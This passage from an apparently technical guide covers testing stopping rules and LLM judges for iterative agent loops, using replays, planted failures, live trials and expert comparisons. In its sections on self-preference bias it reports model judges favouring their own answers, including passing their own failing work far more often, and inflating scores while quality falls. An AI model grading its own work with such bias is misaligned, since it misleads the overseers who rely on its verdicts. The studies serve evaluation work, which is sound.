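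A program should assign the labels from the scores, since models are poor at recognising such failures in a record. Bi and colleagues built 303 test cases by planting failures in runs that had succeeded, and checked each by hand. GPT-5.1 named the right failure type in 18% to 19% of cases when given the full run and a list of the ten types. The system built by Bi and colleagues, which first turns the run into a structured graph, reached 45% to 46%.

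### The semantic early-stopping study

Shrivastava (2026), in *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, used replay to test whether a loop can stop once its drafts no longer change in meaning. A Writer agent used about four supplied passages to answer a question, a Critic agent commented on the answer, and the Writer revised it. The questions came from HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require facts from more than one passage. Shrivastava recorded six rounds for every question, using 20 questions to set the thresholds and another 60 for the test.

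The full rule is a cascade, which checks four signals in order from the second round onwards:

1. Stop if the Critic has approved the answer.
2. Stop if the semantic distance between successive drafts has been below 0.06 twice in a row.
3. Stop if the quality score has not risen since the previous round.
4. Stop after six rounds in any case.

The quality score, from 0 to 1, combined four ratings by a model, such as whether the passages supported the answer. Shrivastava applied the cascade, some of its parts and several fixed limits to the same recorded drafts. Each rule's token count included the tokens used to make its decisions, but not those used only to measure the final quality, since nobody would take that measurement in normal use.

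The changes in the table are relative to running all six rounds, which took 11,070 tokens per question and scored 0.670.

| Rule | Average rounds | Change in tokens | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic distance, with the six-round limit | 3.92 | −38% | −0.004 |
| Critic's approval, with the six-round limit | 6.0 | 0% | 0.000 |
| Three rounds | 3 | −53% | +0.001 |
| One round | 1 | −86% | +0.030 |
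| Full cascade | 2.40 | +129% | −0.004 |
| Best-scoring round, chosen in hindsight | 2.73 | +170% | +0.115 |

Semantic distance alone saved 38% of the tokens at almost the same measured quality. The full cascade ran fewer rounds than the six-round loop but used 129% more tokens, because it called the judge every round. Token counts from the fixed limits suggest that over four-fifths of the cascade's tokens went to the judge. Counting only rounds would have made the cascade look more efficient than the six-round loop.

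The judge helped little, even before counting its cost. If all drafts were equally good and only noise moved the score, a rule that stops when the score fails to rise would stop after 2.7 rounds on average. The cascade stopped after 2.4 rounds. It also had an unfair advantage because the quality score used the correct answer, which no judge would have in real use.

### Why the 38% saving proves less than it seems

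One round did as well as six in this study, so any rule that stopped early would have saved tokens without losing quality. The fixed limit of three rounds saved more than semantic distance did. HotpotQA answers are short, and a single draft is often enough. In Shrivastava's worked example, the question was whether cypress and ajuga are both genera, and the answer grew from 16 words to 162 over four rounds. The study therefore doesn't test whether semantic distance can be used to distinguish a finished report from one that still needs work.

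The gap of 0.115 between the best round and the last is also doubtful, because the same noisy score both chose the best round and measured how good it was. Shrivastava takes the gap as evidence that each question has a much better round that no available signal finds. But if all six drafts were equally good, the highest score would on average be about 1.27 standard deviations above their true quality, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.09 per score would create the whole gap. The p-value reported for semantic distance implies about as much variation between questions as such noise would produce, although real differences between drafts would also add to it. The p-value for the gap itself (about 4 × 10⁻¹¹) doesn't rule out noise, because the highest of six scores can never be below the last.

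Calculating regret has the same problem because it also starts from the best version in the run. The remedy is to take two independent sets of reference readings, choose the best version with one, and measure its quality with the other.

The claim of equal quality is weaker than the small difference suggests. Shrivastava had set 0.02 as the largest acceptable loss and used a non-inferiority test, the one-sided form of an equivalence test, to check whether the data ruled out a loss that large. The data did not rule it out for the 38% saving. The reported figures imply a 90% interval of roughly −0.03 to +0.02, and the test would have needed about 260 questions to have a good chance of passing. The one-round rule passed with 60 questions.

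Shrivastava acknowledges that the judge is noisy and the benchmark is easy, and names a long-form writing task as the next test. The method is more valuable than the numbers. An analyst who replays her own stopping rules on recorded reports should always include fixed limits of one round and three rounds for comparison, because a rule that can't beat a fixed limit isn't worth using.

### Planted cases

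Ordinary recordings may contain few of the situations in which a judge fails, so the analyst should add some, as with the planted rounds in a live run. Each added case again needs a control for which the right answer is the opposite.

| Planted case | How to make it | Right response | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmetic change | Rephrase and reorder version 14, keeping every fact | No gain | A version with one real correction |
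| Damaged version | Have an agent revise version 14 from a false fares table | Keep version 14 | A revision from the true table |
| Impossible goal | Remove the only source for a required figure | Stop and name the obstacle | The same goal with the source in place |
| Late gain | Insert flat rounds before a real improvement | Go on, if the gain justifies the wait | The same flat rounds with nothing after them |

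*MAWILE* (2026), a toolkit for auditing judges, measures the effect of cosmetic changes by comparing two rates. The repeat flip rate is how often a verdict changes when the judge evaluates the same item again, and the invariant flip rate is how often it changes after a rewrite that keeps the meaning. If the rates are 10% and 12%, most of the changes after a rewrite are noise, but if they are 2% and 12%, the rewriting causes most of them. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) also tests judges with cosmetic changes, such as reformatting, paraphrases and changes of length, and adds edits that should reverse the verdict.

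Damage should look plausible, such as a neat cost table that uses last year's fares. Wu and colleagues produced such damage by altering the problem that the repairing agent read, while the checking model kept the original. In one case, a charge applied every 10 minutes, and the agent correctly calculated a total of $75, but only four of eight verdicts accepted it. In the repairing agent's copy, the interval was 17 minutes, so it changed the answer to $40, and six of eight verdicts accepted the wrong total.

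Planted damage can reverse the ranking of the rules. In ordinary runs on school mathematics problems, always making five repairs, whatever the verdicts, raised the share of correct answers from 74.0% to 87.5%. In runs with planted damage, the same policy cut the share from 70.0% to 11.6%. Wu and colleagues' rule did well in both kinds of run, with 84.5% and 72.2% of answers correct, although in the damaged runs it was not clearly better than making no repairs.

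Their explanation uses two rates that anyone can count in recordings with reference scores. Let α be the chance that a round fixes a wrong version and β the chance that it breaks a right one. If b is the probability that the current version is right, another round helps on average only when

b < α / (α + β)

In the ordinary runs, α was 0.423 and β was 0.020, so repairing made sense until the agent was about 95% sure its answer was right. In the damaged runs, α was 0.320 and β was 0.786, which lowered the limit to 29%. Because 70% of answers were right at the start, even the first repair was a mistake. These rates are specific to the agent and task, and the rule works only if the judge can tell right answers from wrong ones. With a Llama model that could barely do so as the judge, the rule left only 22.3% of answers correct, compared with 80.3% when no repairs were made. The replay therefore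 has to be repeated whenever the judge changes.

The test should include impossible goals because agents handle them badly. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) found that systems rarely recognised a goal as unachievable, yet almost never gave up on a solvable one. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) measures this with a "false continue rate", the share of impossible tasks on which an agent carries on. It also compares the tokens an agent uses before it gives up early with those it uses before it finally fails, which shows how many tokens a correct "impossible" verdict would save. Both studies tested agents rather than separate judges, but the measures suit either.

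Runs with late gains test how long a rule waits before stopping. Suppose the eight scores were 50, 62, 70, 74, 73, 72, 71 and 90. Rules with a patience of 1, 2 or 3 would all stop before round 8 and have a regret of 16 (90 minus 74), and only a patience of 4 or more would reach the 90. But if the control run, which has no late gain, is identical up to round 7, no judge could tell the two apart at that point. The pair can then measure only the trade-off between missing a late gain and running wasted rounds. Testing whether a judge can foresee a late gain requires a clue in the flat rounds, such as a half-finished restructuring.

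A test should also include runs where a late gain follows a large improvement and runs where it follows repeated failures. *Agentic Auto-Scheduling* (2025) reports that a language model used to speed up programs often stopped prematurely in both situations.

### What a recording cannot show

A recording of an agent that worked without feedback can't show how the agent would have responded to a new judge's comments. Suppose the judge would have told it after round 5, "The cost section uses last year's fares." The agent might then have opened the spreadsheet and produced a much better version 6, or it might have rewritten a section that was correct.

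Replaying a recorded run is valid as long as the stopping rule doesn't affect the agent's work before ending the run. A rule that reads scores and sends nothing to the agent meets this condition. A judge that sends its reasons back to the agent, as in Claude Code and OpenHands, does not, and neither does a rule that sends the agent its remaining budget. The full loop given earlier can be replayed only until it first runs the plateau tests or returns the agent to the best version, because every later round would have started from a different point than in the recording.

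A replay can even get the direction of an effect wrong. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) proves this for a simple learner that chooses twice between two options. The learner first picks the worse option and gets no reward, which pushes it towards the better one. Giving that result less weight would therefore make the outcome worse, but a replay on the fixed record suggests it would make the outcome better. For the same reason, an early rejection of the bus report could look like a wasted round in the recording.

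In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) found that a model that predicted failure well on recorded runs could still make live runs worse. They trained a small model to predict from an agent's steps whether the run would fail. On recorded steps from unseen tasks, it ranked failures above successes 94% of the time. They then let it intervene in live runs by undoing the agent's last action or adding a warning. On HotpotQA, the agent running on MiniMax-M2.1 fell from 64.0% of questions solved to 38.5% at best. The agent on GLM-4.7 did no better than its original 70.3%, and the agent on Qwen-3-8B lost at least 2.3 points.

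Almost all the harm came from interventions in the first two steps, when the agent would otherwise have succeeded at once. After being sent back, it often abandoned a correct answer. Better-worded feedback did not reliably prevent this, and its effects could not have been predicted from recordings of undisturbed runs. When a short explanation replaced the standard warning, Qwen's result rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, but MiniMax's fell from 36.7% to 24.7%.

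### When to run a live trial

A live trial is necessary whenever the judge's output can change what the agent does next. It is also a sensible last check on a rule that did well in replay. After their replays, Feng and colleagues ran the agent live with an average of 4.4 tools instead of 7, and it solved about as many tasks. Liu also tested evidence-carrying termination first on snapshots and then with agents that kept working.

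The simplest trial runs each task with and without the judge's feedback. Vasudev and colleagues recommend 50 to 100 tasks and three rates: p is the share of tasks that fail without feedback, r the share of those failures that feedback rescues, and d the share of successes that it ruins. Then

change in success = p × r − (1 − p) × d

which is positive only if p > d / (r + d). In a pilot on 50 simulated household tasks, p was 89%, r about 12% and d about 56%. The threshold was therefore about 82%, and the formula predicted a gain of 4.5 points. On all 202 tasks, the best variant gained 2.8. The prediction had the right sign, but d was a rough estimate, since only five or six of the 50 tasks succeeded without feedback in each pass.

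Such a trial also needs a control in which the agent runs twice without feedback, because an agent's results vary between runs and some failures turn into successes by chance. In Vasudev and colleagues' HotpotQA test, choosing the better of two runs would have raised Qwen's result by 11 points, so about 11 questions in 100 changed from failure to success without feedback. These chance changes cancel out in the overall success rate, but they inflate both r and d.

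Restarting a run from a saved point is a middle option between a fixed recording and a full trial, and it is less expensive than the trial. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) describes a replay service that restores a saved state of the agent's surroundings, substitutes a different action and lets the agent continue. For the bus report, the program could restore the folder and the conversation as they were after round 5, add the judge's comment in some copies but not in others, and run three more rounds in each. Each copy then needs only three new rounds instead of eight, all of them after the decision being tested. This works only if the program can restore everything the agent depends on, which is easy for a folder of documents and much harder for a website that other people are using.

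## Checking the judge against human experts

A replay needs reference scores that the judge had no part in producing. For a report or a piece of advice, the best reference is usually scores from people who know the subject. The judge's scores will rarely match theirs, but to return the best version, it only needs to rank the versions in the right order, especially the best ones.

Suppose a group of experts and two judges score six versions of the bus report out of ten.

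| Version | Experts | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 7.1 | 4.1 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 7.8 | 4.6 |
| 3 | **6.0** | **8.9** | 5.2 |
| 4 | 5.5 | 8.4 | 5.3 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| 6 | 3.5 | 6.9 | **5.5** |

Judge A scores every version about three points too high, but it ranks all six exactly as the experts do, so a loop that used it would return version 3. Judge B is off by only 0.7 points on average, but its scores keep rising while the report gets worse. A loop that used it would return version 6, which the experts liked least.

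Spearman's rank correlation measures agreement about order:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between a version's two ranks, and n is the number of versions. ρ ranges from 1 for identical orders to −1 for reversed orders. Judge A has a ρ of 1 and Judge B has −0.26. The formula treats all positions alike, but the top one matters most for deciding when to stop. With 11 versions, a judge that put the worst one first and ordered the other ten perfectly would still have a ρ of 0.5. The location of the peak therefore needs a separate check.

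Some decisions in the loop depend on the scores themselves. For example, if the goal sets a pass mark of 7, Judge A approves version 1. Scoring every version too high by the same amount doesn't affect whether a gain meets the minimum, but a judge that adds only half a point for each point of improvement the experts see will reject worthwhile gains as too small.

### Eleven rounds of advice for rice farmers

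In *Agentic Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Agentic XAI) to Explore Better Explanations*, Yamaguchi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had experts score every round of an agent's work. They began with data from 28 rice fields on a Japanese farm. A statistical model predicted the yield from soil, weather and farming methods, and a chart showed how much each factor affected the predictions.

In round 0, the agent, Claude Sonnet 4, wrote advice for farmers from that chart alone. In each of the next ten rounds, it looked for gaps in its advice, wrote code for further analyses, read the results and rewrote the advice. It kept the whole conversation from one round to the next.

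Twelve crop scientists with doctorates and 14 models from five companies then scored all 11 versions from 1 to 7 on seven criteria. Each evaluator received the versions in random order, without round numbers.

The scientists' average rose from 3.68 at round 0 to 4.91 at round 3, then fell to 2.64 at round 10, more than a point below the start. The models' average rose from 4.78 to 6.21 at round 4, then fell to 5.18.

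The early gains are easy to see in the text. In round 0, the agent recommended shallow flooding in hot periods without giving a depth. In round 3, it gave a depth of 3 to 5 centimetres for cool periods and a temperature at which to protect the plants. In later rounds, it added investment returns, simulations and risk estimates, until it had accumulated 93 charts.

| Criterion | Models' score minus scientists' | Rank correlation (95% interval) | Scientists' peak round | Models' peak round |
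|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | +2.27 | 0.58 (−0.28 to 0.79) | 4 | 3 |
| Relevance to the farm | +1.42 | 0.81 (0.34 to 0.88) | 3 | 2 and 4 |
| Scientific credibility | +2.08 | 0.90 (0.37 to 0.99) | 3 | 2 and 4 |
| Practicality | +2.06 | 0.83 (0.39 to 0.94) | 2 and 3 | 4 |
| Specificity | +1.63 | 0.88 (0.43 to 0.95) | 2 and 3 | 2 and 4 |
| Conciseness | +1.62 | 0.80 (0.45 to 0.90) | 1 and 3 | 0 |
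| Attention to costs | +1.53 | 0.71 (−0.19 to 0.92) | 7 and 8 | 9 |
| Average of all seven | +1.80 | 0.76 (0.09 to 0.94) | 3 | 4 |

The models scored every criterion higher than the scientists did, by 1.4 to 2.3 points. A loop with a pass mark of 6 would have accepted round 4 on the models' average, although the scientists' average never reached 5. But the models ranked the rounds in largely the same order as the scientists, and the two groups' highest scores were never more than one round apart. With only 11 rounds to rank, the intervals are wide, and two of them include zero.

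The models got one important comparison wrong. They rated the final version (round 10) above the first draft (round 0), while the scientists rated it well below. The models' average score fell by 1.03 points after its peak, and the scientists' fell by 2.26.

The cost criterion has a fault that changing the judge cannot fix. The farm's data contained no prices, so the agent's economic advice had no basis in the data. Both groups still gave the advice rising scores, because they were scoring whether it addressed costs, which it did. If the rubric had given this criterion most of the weight, the scores would have peaked at round 7 or later, even with crop scientists as judges.

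### The best judge and the worst

Most users can afford only one judge or a few, so Yamaguchi and colleagues also checked each model separately. They counted how many of the eight series of scores in the table had the model's peak within one round of the scientists' peak. Gemini 3.0 Pro did best, with seven of the eight (87.5%). Claude Sonnet 4, which had written the advice, did worst, with one (12.5%).

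When the peak is not in the first or last round, three of the 11 rounds count as a hit, so a judge that picked rounds at random would be right 27% of the time, or on about two series out of eight. If the series were independent, it would do as badly as Sonnet 4 about 31% of the time and as well as Gemini about once in 1,500 tries. Ties in the table raise the odds of a hit a little.

However, the series are far from independent. One is the average of the other seven, and an evaluator that scores round 3 highly in one series will tend to do so in the others. A program that always answered "round 3" would also have scored seven out of eight, if either of two tied peaks counts as a hit. One run therefore isn't enough to tell a good judge from a fixed limit that happens to suit that run.

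This result can't show where the next run will peak, because it comes from one agent writing one series of drafts about one farm. A second attempt might have peaked at round 1 or round 7. No farmers scored the advice, and nobody tried it in a field.

The evaluators also scored a complete set of versions, whereas a live judge must decide after round 4 without seeing round 5. The researchers suggest stopping when the highest score so far stops improving. On three criteria, the models' scores peaked at both round 2 and round 4 with a dip between them, so stopping after one round without improvement would have ended the loop by round 3. The researchers describe their procedure as guidance from a single case, without formal guarantees.

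### When the judge grades its own model's work

Sonnet 4's poor result is weak evidence of self-preference, a model's tendency to favour its own output. Sonnet 4 had written all 11 versions, so a general bias toward its own writing would have raised every score and left the peak in place. To misplace the peak, it had to favour some of its drafts over others, perhaps because it gave higher scores for the extra analyses it had chosen to add. It may also just be a weak judge of farming advice.

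Better evidence comes from medicine. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, without names. The measure of bias was

bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the answer's own model

On average, models ranked their own answers 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. The bias ranged from 0.32 positions for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Hiding the names didn't reduce the bias, which was 1.24 with names hidden and 1.15 with names shown on the 200 questions that the models ranked both ways. Removing the scoring criteria didn't reduce it either.

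A judge that gives its own work low scores may still favor it in the ranking. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did on a five-point scale, yet ranked them 2.2 positions higher. Ansari and colleagues had not finished their review by physicians, so their results show that the judges disagree but not which ones are right.

Judges can favor their own answers even when the criteria are exact. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used requirements that a program could verify, such as "no commas". When an answer failed a requirement, some judges were more than 50% more likely to pass it if they had written it. On programming tasks, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to pass a failing answer if GPT-5 had written it, but such errors were rare because 97% of its verdicts were correct.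 The bias was worst when judges compared two answers side by side. A majority vote of five judges from different model families reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that researchers have overestimated the effect. A judge that can't solve a problem may choose its own wrong answer simply because it can't tell which answer is right. They therefore replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's equally wrong answer and calculated

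surplus = P(judge picks its own wrong answer) − P(judge picks the other model's wrong answer)

When they repeated four earlier studies with this control, uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference. Some judges still showed clear self-preference beyond what uncertainty explained, such as 23 percentage points for Gemma 2 9B on one set of open-ended questions. Most of the models were small or old, and Ansari and colleagues did not use this control, so it is unclear how much of the bias in the newer models would remain with it.

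A judge from another family should help if the original judge favours its own family's style, but if the task is too hard for the original judge, a different model that finds it equally hard will make similar mistakes. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) supports both explanations. Much of the stronger models' preference for their own answers was justified because those answers were better, but harmful preference persisted where the judge did the task badly itself. On one set of questions, *UDA* (2025) reports that judges ranged from 38% underrating to 90% overrating of their own work.

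In a stopping loop, self-preference does the most harm when the two versions have different writers. This happens when the judge compares the analyst's draft with the agent's first revision, or when a different model writes the rival version in a plateau test.

In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) simulated academic publishing with agents that wrote, reviewed and revised papers. When a model reviewer scored papers on the same topics, the model-written paper won 66% of the comparisons and the human-written one 26%. Human reviewers did not share that preference, and the models' papers contained predicted results instead of real experiments. But when agents revised low-scoring papers, human evaluators also saw an improvement. For the bus report, this suggests that the jump from the analyst's draft to the agent's first version needs the closest human check.

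### When the experts disagree

Experts may not agree on which version is best. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), pairs of scientists assessed the same comments from reviews of scientific papers. They agreed 85.8% of the time on whether a comment was correct, but only 59.9% of the time on how significant it was. A stopping judge has to assess significance whenever it decides whether the remaining faults justify another round.

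Disagreement between models can help identify hard cases. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared the labels that people and models gave to texts. Experts agreed with each other 93% of the time when the models agreed, but only 60% when the models disagreed. An analyst with little expert time could therefore send experts the versions on which several judges disagree. She should also include some on which the judges agree, or she would miss any error they all share.

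A fair target for a judge is to agree with an expert about as well as another expert does. Judges sometimes reach it. In *CQA-Eval* (2025), GPT-4o agreed with experts at least as well as they agreed with each other on whether clinical answers were correct and relevant.

Literature reviews were harder to judge. *LitReview Arena* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected about 3,000 blind comparisons from researchers who knew the topics. When ordinary model judges ranked the competing systems, their rankings had a correlation of only about 0.47 with the researchers' ranking. A judge that received examples of the researchers' preferences and human-written notes on gaps in the field reached about 0.78, close to the consistency among the researchers. That is a good reason to give a judge some of the expert rankings as examples, as long as they don't come from the runs used to test it. However,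 the study compared reviews by different systems, and successive drafts by one agent are usually harder to tell apart.

A test also needs some strong drafts that leave little to improve. In *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement*, Ling, Admassu and Rosenthal (2026) asked 100 finance professionals to compare business briefs with revised versions, without knowing which was which. The revisions were better overall, but most of the gain came from briefs that started out weak. If a test used only weak drafts, a judge that always prefers the revision would score very well.

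Experts sometimes disagree because they want different things. If one transport planner ranks versions by cost and another by access for disabled passengers, averaging their rankings may select a version that neither would choose. The analyst has to resolve that conflict when defining the goal, before testing any judge.

### Screening a judge

Yamaguchi and colleagues recommend scoring one pilot run with experts, keeping the judges whose peaks fall within one round of the experts' peak, and excluding models from the agent's own family. That is a good start, but it selects judges on the same run that is supposed to show they work. For a council that produces many reports, a stronger procedure would be:

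1. **Collect runs.** The analyst takes 12 recorded runs on different reports, including some with strong first drafts and some in which the agent did damage. From each she picks six versions, including the first and the last.
2. **Blind and shuffle.** A program hides the same details as in the blind comparison of two drafts, and gives each reader a different order.
3. **Rank.** Three experts rank the versions, with ties allowed, and two of them read each run. They also mark any version they would be willing to send to the council, which provides a check on the judge's pass mark.
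4. **Measure the experts.** The analyst checks how often the two readers of a run chose the same best version. Where they chose different ones, she accepts either.
5. **Select.** Several candidate judges from outside the agent's family apply the same criteria to six of the runs. They receive the versions in their original order, as in a replay. The analyst keeps the best two or three judges.
6. **Test.** She tries those judges on the other six runs. She records how often each finds the experts' best version and how far down the experts' ranking its other choices fall. She compares the results with a fixed rule, such as "always take the third version".

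Steps 5 and 6 need different runs because the judge that scores best out of many does so partly by luck. A judge that guesses has a one-in-six chance of choosing the best of six versions. If 14 judges all guessed independently, there is about a 59% chance that at least one would be right on three or more of six runs. On six new runs, that judge would probably be right about once. A guessing judge is right on four or more of six runs less than 1% of the time, while a judge with a true success rate of 70% does this about 74% of the time.

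If each draft takes 12 minutes to read, each expert needs nearly ten hours for 48 drafts. *iRULER* (2026) reduced the reading per expert when checking model scores on 96 essays. Two English tutors both read 24 of the essays and divided the other 72 between them. The shared essays measured how well the tutors agreed, and the rest enlarged the sample with half as much reading per essay.

Statistical tests can also help decide whether a model may replace one of the human readers. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes one for cases where the same people have rated every item. Its successor, *AltRA-Test* (2026), also works when different people rate different items. It repeatedly swaps one human rating for the model's and checks whether agreement within the group falls by more than a set margin. About 100 items are often enough. But as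 in a replay, 72 drafts from 12 runs count for less than 72 separate items. Passing such a test doesn't guarantee that the judge finds the peak.

The analyst with a single bus report can't justify any of this, but she can take five shuffled drafts from an earlier run, rank them herself, and see whether the judge chooses her favorite. If it chooses the draft she ranked last, she should try another judge. If it chooses her favorite, she has learned little, because a random choice would match hers one time in five.

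The analyst has to repeat the screening, like the replay, whenever the judge's model changes, but this takes little work because she can reuse the expert rankings. Changing the agent takes more work. The new agent will make different mistakes and may peak at a different round, so the analyst needs new recordings and new expert rankings. The change can also put the agent and the judge in the same model family. If the council replaces Claude with Gemini as its agent, a Gemini judge that passed the screening will be grading work from its own model family.

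Between screenings, an expert can compare the version the loop returns with another from the same run, without knowing which is which. If the expert often prefers the other one, the judge is no longer finding the best version.
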